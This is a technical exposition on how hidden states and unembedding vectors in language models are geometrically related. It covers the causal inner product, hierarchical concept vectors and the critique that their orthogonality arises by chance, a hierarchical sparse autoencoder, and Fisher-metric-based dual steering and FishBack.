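When the coordinates change, hidden states and unembedding vectors transform in opposite ways, as displacements and probes do. The unembedding vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is a probe, because its dot product with a hidden state h gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". Adding this difference to h would treat a probe as a displacement, and the effect would depend on the coordinates. An inner product converts probes into displacements through a matrix M. If a is a difference between unembedding vectors, Ma is a displacement, provided that M changes along with the coordinates.

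### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed choosing M so that the geometry reflects meaning. They define a concept as a variable that depends on the context and influences the next token, such as the gender of a noun. Each concept is defined by word pairs that differ only in that variable, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, since a word can be English or French whatever its gender. Being an animal and being a mammal are not separable, because nothing can be a mammal without being an animal.

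If a concept has a linear representation, the difference between the unembedding vectors in each of its word pairs points in the same direction. Let a be that direction for one concept and b for another. The matrix M defines a causal inner product if aᵀMb = 0 whenever the two concepts are causally separable.

Such an M converts the probe for a concept into a steering direction. Suppose a displacement δ of h changes one concept without affecting any concept separable from it. Then δ·b = 0 for each of those concepts. The vector Ma has the same property by definition. In d dimensions, only one line is perpendicular to d − 1 independent directions, so with enough separable concepts, δ must be parallel to Ma.

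Park, Choe and Veitch estimate M as Σ_E⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counting equally. This is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and using the ordinary dot product. The estimate is justified if separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. To see why, write each centred unembedding vector as a sum of d concept directions a₁, …, a_d with varying coefficients. If the coefficients are uncorrelated and have variances v₁, …, v_d, then

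Σ_E = Σₖ vₖaₖaₖᵀ, and so aⱼᵀΣ_E⁻¹aₖ = 0 for j ≠ k.

The condition depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary, so it can fail even for concepts that are separable in meaning. If a larger share of the vocabulary's French words than of its English words were feminine, gender and language would be correlated, and whitening would not make their directions exactly orthogonal. Counting tokens equally also gives rare tokens as much influence on Σ_E as common ones. Zipfian whitening addresses this problem for word embeddings.

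Park, Choe and Veitch tested this on the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the concepts for which they found linear representations, including gender, translation, plurality, and countries and their capitals. They did not find a linear representation for the relation between a part and its whole. Directions for causally separable concepts were orthogonal under the causal inner product.

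### Hierarchies of concepts

The method needs pairs of single tokens, which many concepts lack. Animal words, for example, have no natural counterparts that differ only in not naming an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore represent an attribute by the set of tokens that have it. One attribute is subordinate to another if its set is a subset of the other's, as mammal words are a subset of animal words.

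Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, because if "cat" had a larger one than "dog", adding the vector would favour "cat". All other words must also share a single dot product, which a suitable choice of c sets to zero. Park and colleagues set the vector's length to the projection that animal words share, so that the vectors of different attributes can be added and subtracted.

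Their main theorem is that, under a causal inner product,

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal distinguishes mammals from other animals. Adding ℓ_animal must not affect that distinction, so the difference must be perpendicular to ℓ_animal. ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird are therefore each the sum of ℓ_animal and a perpendicular part, and sharing ℓ_animal should give them a fairly high cosine. Park and colleagues also show that the vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a simplex if the model can assign any probabilities to the four.

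They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. They estimated each category's vector by whitening the unembedding vectors and applying a variant of Fisher's discriminant. They regularised the covariance because most categories have fewer words than the space has dimensions.

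Park and colleagues found that words in the same category share a direction. In one test, they estimated a category's vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the other 30%. On a scale where words in the category should score 1 and others 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words scored close to 0.

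Another test added the direction for a contrast, such as plant to animal, to the hidden state. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds between the words on either side of that contrast, and between the words on either side of a subordinate contrast.

| Direction added | Change in log-odds | Subordinate contrast | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
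| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the words in the table were also used to estimate the vectors. With so many dimensions, even an arbitrary list of words would pass this test. For two lists of 200 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the difference between the lists' averages, scaled to length 1, raises the log-odds between the lists by about 4.5 and barely changes the odds within either list. The side effects also cancel only on average, not for each pair of words. A shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by 3.4.

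### Right angles by chance

Park and colleagues also found that the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent was close to zero throughout the WordNet hierarchy. Critics object that it is also close to zero for meaningless categories. Lee and colleagues credit Golechha and co-authors with observing that random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02 in Gemma-2B.

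The critics reran the published method on other word lists. Words for joy and sadness, as two kinds of emotion, gave the same right angles as the animal words, and so did five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated things each. Real animal categories gave right angles and simplices even when random vectors replaced the trained unembedding matrix.

The emotions are the least convincing of these cases. The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but under the theory, two subordinate concepts share their parent's component, and words for opposite emotions have a lot in common. The nonsense categories and the random matrix are much stronger evidence, because neither contains a learned hierarchy.

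A small example shows why the result is automatic. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and whitening has made their vectors orthogonal and of length 1. Put a, b and c in one invented category, and let a alone be a subcategory. Represent each by the average of its tokens:

m = (a + b + c)/3, and m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The parent is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, as the theorem requires, even though the categories are meaningless. Each category's vector must be the average of its members' vectors. If the parent were the sum s = a + b + c instead, the dot product would be s·(a − s) = 1 − 3 = −2. With averages, the relation holds for any set S inside a larger set T, because the dot product of their averages is 1/|T|, which is also the squared length of T's average. Centring the six vectors before whitening gives each pair a cosine of −1/5, but the relation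 still holds.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its unembedding vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, which is enough to produce the pattern approximately. Simplices are even less informative, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

Some of Park and colleagues' controls for chance are weak. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this is bound to happen. If the child c and the random parent r are orthogonal and equally long, then (c − r)·r = −‖r‖², and the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71.

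In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. The right angles remained because, as they acknowledge, the word sets overlap. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

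This shows learned structure, but perhaps only the kind that the held-out words had already revealed. Suppose each category vector is a plain average of random vectors, and the child category has half as many words as the parent. With separate 70% samples, the expected cosine is about −0.24, because the child's average shares only part of the sampling noise in the parent's average. Real words in a category have a common component that can outweigh this noise. The control can therefore detect that component without showing that the hierarchy creates the right angles.

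So the critique shows that right angles and simplices aren't evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what follows if exact linear representations exist. It also doesn't show that chance explains the results on held-out words or the similarity between the vectors of related categories, such as mammals and birds. That similarity disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors.

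Neither finding shows that whitening is the correct choice. A linear score for held-out words has an exact counterpart in the unwhitened space. Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared when they centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, but we would also expect this if whitening itself produces the right angles.

### An autoencoder with a hierarchy

A hierarchy can be useful even if right angles are poor evidence for it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds one into a sparse autoencoder. Each top-level feature, such as "dog", has a small autoencoder for more specific features, such as "corgi". The small autoencoder works in a low-dimensional subspace, runs only when its parent feature is active, and activates only one of its features at a time. The representation of a corgi is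 then the sum of a dog vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

They trained it on a billion hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed them better than a standard Top-K autoencoder, as measured by both explained variance and the language model's loss. Some of the improvement may come from having more features in total, since each top-level feature had 16 or 64 more specific ones. For example, one top-level feature responded to marriage, and its more specific features included ones for divorce and engagement.

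The training loss also includes a penalty, based on Park, Choe and Veitch's theory, that pushes each feature's encoder direction to be orthogonal to every other feature's decoder direction. An encoder direction is a probe and a decoder direction is a displacement, so their dot product doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates and needs no special inner product. Muchane and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the number of features that never became active, but they were unsure whether it made the features easier to combine.

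These results support organising features in a hierarchy, but they don't test the whitened geometry, because the hidden states came from an intermediate layer and the training used ordinary squared error. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against using the method's theorems to justify claims about earlier layers.

### The Fisher metric

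The causal inner product is the same in every context. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, instead measure a change in the hidden state by how much it changes the model's prediction in that context. For a small displacement δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ, where

F = Σₜ pₜ(eₜ − ē)(eₜ − ē)ᵀ and ē = Σₜ pₜeₜ.

F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its predicted probability pₜ. The displacement δ changes the score of token t by δ·eₜ, and δᵀFδ is the variance of these changes under the prediction, so it is close to zero when δ raises the scores of all plausible tokens equally.

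The causal inner product has a similar form. Whitening the unembedding vectors transforms hidden states by the inverse transpose of the whitening map, so a hidden-state displacement δ has squared length δᵀΣ_Eδ. This is the variance of the same score changes when every token is weighted equally. Σ_E is therefore the Fisher matrix of a model that assigns every token the same probability, which a trained model almost never does.

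Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and δ changes the gap between their scores by s. The variance is then p(1 − p)s², which is 0.25s² at p = 0.5 and 0.0099s² at p = 0.99. The same displacement therefore changes the prediction about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, measured by KL divergence.

Because F varies with h, a fixed geometry doesn't capture the effects of moving in a straight line between hidden states. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.899, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.1, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. Halfway between the two hidden states, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities, so the probability of "the" rises from 0.1 at both ends to about 0.62. Park and colleagues saw this effect in real models. Halfway between the captions "a black dog"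 and "a white dog", an image model strongly favoured a black-and-white dog.

They also interpolated between the average unembedding vectors ē of the two contexts. The resulting prediction is the softmax's closest approximation to an equal mixture of the two original predictions, so both cities stay likely.

### Dual steering

Steering along a straight line can similarly push probability onto unrelated tokens. Let β be a linear probe whose dot product with h gives the log-odds of a concept, up to a constant. The usual method adds a multiple of β to h, which is the shortest route to a given score in ordinary distance. Park and colleagues instead look for the hidden state that reaches the score with the smallest change in prediction, measured by the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one. The gradient of this divergence with respect to the new hidden state is ē_new − ē_old. At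 the minimum it must be parallel to β, so

ē_new = ē_old + sβ for some number s.

This method is called dual steering because it adds the probe β to the average unembedding vector instead of to the hidden state h. For a small step, the displacement of h is proportional to F⁻¹β. The causal inner product gives the same formula with Σ_E in place of F.

Minimising the total change in prediction isn't quite the same as minimising side effects, because some of the change is intended. Park and colleagues prove that the two coincide if the prediction separates into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. When steering from male to female, for example, the odds of "mother" against "father" would have to equal the odds of "aunt" against "uncle". Steering could then move probability from "father" to "mother" while leaving their combined probability, and that of "friend", unchanged. For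 the odds to match in every context, all such pairs would have to differ by exactly the same unembedding vector, which is at best approximately true. The proof also assumes that the probe gives the right odds for every hidden state, which Park and colleagues call a stringent requirement.

There is also a practical problem when F has eigenvalues of zero. For example, if the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, along the difference between those two tokens' unembedding vectors, so no small change to the average unembedding vector can point from "father" towards "mother". Park and colleagues therefore use (F + αI)⁻¹β with a small constant α, take a short step, and recompute F. In directions where F is close to zero, α dominates and the step goes along β, as in ordinary steering, so the method again depends on the coordinates.

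The experiments tested dual steering on the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, using ordinary web text and concepts such as changing verbs to the third person or English to French. They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. Each probe was a difference between group averages of either hidden states or average unembedding vectors. Both steering methods pushed the probability of the target concept close to 1, but dual steering generally preserved the rest of the prediction better.

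In one example, the text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs gave a lot of probability to the word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering of MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result.

Ordinary steering often worked well when the direction was the mean difference between hidden states. With this direction, the divergence of the off-target prediction stayed low for several concepts, although the ranking of unrelated tokens could still change considerably. This fits the earlier steering results, where mean differences worked better than probes. A mean difference is already a displacement between hidden states, so it can be added to a hidden state without conversion.

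Park and colleagues also criticise the use of score differences to test steering, as in the WordNet experiments. When other tokens' scores rise, the probabilities of "king" and "King" can both fall sharply while the gap between their scores stays the same. A test that compares only those two words would not detect the drop.

### Carrying the metric to earlier layers

Most steering acts on intermediate layers, where F doesn't apply directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend it using the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to an earlier one. A small displacement δ at the earlier layer moves the last hidden state by about Jδ, so it changes the prediction by about ½δᵀGδ, where

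G = JᵀFJ.

This is the pullback metric. A probe β on the last hidden state becomes q = Jᵀβ at the earlier layer. The displacement that changes the concept by a given amount while changing the prediction least is proportional to G⁻¹q. The inverse is regularised because G is nearly singular.

Lengths measured with G, unlike ordinary cosines, don't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the hidden state. If we replace the hidden state h with Dh, where D is an invertible matrix, and adjust the later layers to undo the change, J becomes JD⁻¹ and every displacement keeps the same length under G.

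Wang and colleagues found that G was far from a multiple of the identity. In GPT-2 Small, its effective rank was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions. For these two larger models, they approximated G with at most 50 directions, so the effective rank they measured couldn't have exceeded 1.2%.

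They steered the models to change verbs to the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and compared methods at the same probability of the target form. They scored each method by the KL divergence among tokens outside the verb pairs. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's divergence to FishBack's, and the share of cases in which FishBack did better. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

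| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (contrastive activation addition) | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| FishBack with the identity in place of G | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The comparison with the identity matrix is the fairest test of the metric, since the rest of the procedure stays the same. To second order, FishBack must change the whole prediction least, because that is what it minimises. The experiments show that the advantage holds for large steps and extends to unrelated tokens. But the score rescales the probabilities of those tokens to sum to 1, so it doesn't measure how much probability moves between them and the verb pairs as a whole. Each comparison also leaves out cases where either method failed to reach the target.

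In the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three-quarters of the way through, FishBack had no significant advantage over the version with the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues explain that G is less uneven there, which leaves less to correct. Their theory also predicts a larger gain when q spreads over many eigenvectors of G. This measure of spread correlated with the gain at 0.50 and 0.62 in the deepest layers, but the correlation was close to zero in the early layers, where the gains were largest.

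### Variance and effect

The covariance of the hidden states, Σ, measures how much they vary in each direction, while F and G measure how much a change in each direction affects the prediction, and neither quantity determines the other.

Suppose hidden states have variances of 100 and 1 along two axes, and a probe is β = (1, 1). For a fixed change in the probe's output, the smallest step relative to the natural variation points along Σβ = (100, 1), almost entirely along the first axis. Suppose also that the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the prediction is more sensitive to the first axis. The step that changes the prediction least then points along F⁻¹β = (0.01, 1), almost entirely along the second axis. If the two Fisher entries were swapped and the covariance stayed the same, both steps would point the same way.

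LLaMA-2, a trained model, shows a similar mismatch. Its massive activations barely vary from text to text, but the model fails when they are set to zero. G could also understate their importance, because it describes only the effects of small changes.

G also measures only the effect on the next token. A hidden state can hold information that the model uses only when attention at a later token reads from it. A direction that carries such information could have almost no length under G, even if the rest of the text depends on it.
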